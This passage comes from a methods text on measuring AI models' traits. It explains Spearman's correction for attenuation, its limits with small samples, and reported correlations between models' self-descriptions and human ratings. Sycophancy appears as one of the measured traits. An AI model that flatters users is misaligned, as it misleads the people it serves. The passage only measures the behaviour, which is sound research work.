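If both methods use Maya's case, a model's unusual reaction to weddings could affect both scores. To correct for this, the tester has to estimate the covariance between the two model-by-situation interactions, divide it by the number of shared situations, and subtract the result from the covariance of the averages. Otherwise, the correlation will reflect these particular situations as well as the models' general tendencies.

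### Correcting for unreliability

A tester who has only the observed correlation and the reliability of each test can estimate the same quantity with a formula that Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Random error in either test lowers the observed correlation, and the formula estimates what the correlation would be without that error. Suppose the conduct test has few situations because each is hard to build, so its relative error variance is 6 and its reliability is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.40. The observed variances are 5 for the questionnaire and 10 for the conduct test, so the observed correlation is 1/√(5 × 10), or 0.14. The correction gives 0.14/√(0.80 × 0.40), or 0.25, the same as the universe-score correlation.

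The reliabilities must cover the same conditions as the conclusion. If the tester estimated them only from agreement between repeated runs, they would be too high and the correction would be too small.

When reliability is low, the correction also magnifies chance error. With 12 models and no true relationship, an observed correlation has a standard error of about 0.30. Dividing by √(0.80 × 0.40) increases this to 0.53. If the conduct test's reliability were only 0.10, the standard error would be 1.07, and the corrected figure could easily exceed 1, the maximum for a correlation.

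In Contreras's results for verbosity, the questionnaire correlated at 0.40 with the human ratings, whose reliability was only 0.31. Correcting for unreliability raised the correlation to 0.71. But the interval for the observed correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and applying the same correction to both ends gives a range from about −0.3 to 1.2, before allowing for any uncertainty in the reliability itself. Models may describe their own verbosity fairly accurately, but these data are also compatible with no relationship. For the other four traits, the corrected correlations were between −0.18 and 0.26, so unreliable ratings probably don't explain most of the gap between the questionnaire and the ratings.

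The formula also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. With the example's reliabilities, the formula would raise the same-conversation correlation for sycophancy from 0.47 to 0.83, even though that correlation disappeared when Kocielnik and colleagues used separate conversations.

Collecting more data on conduct would be better than applying a large correction. In the example, six times as many situations would raise the conduct test's reliability from 0.40 to 0.80. The tester also needs enough models. Contreras estimates that an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would require about 50 models, twice as many as the study had.
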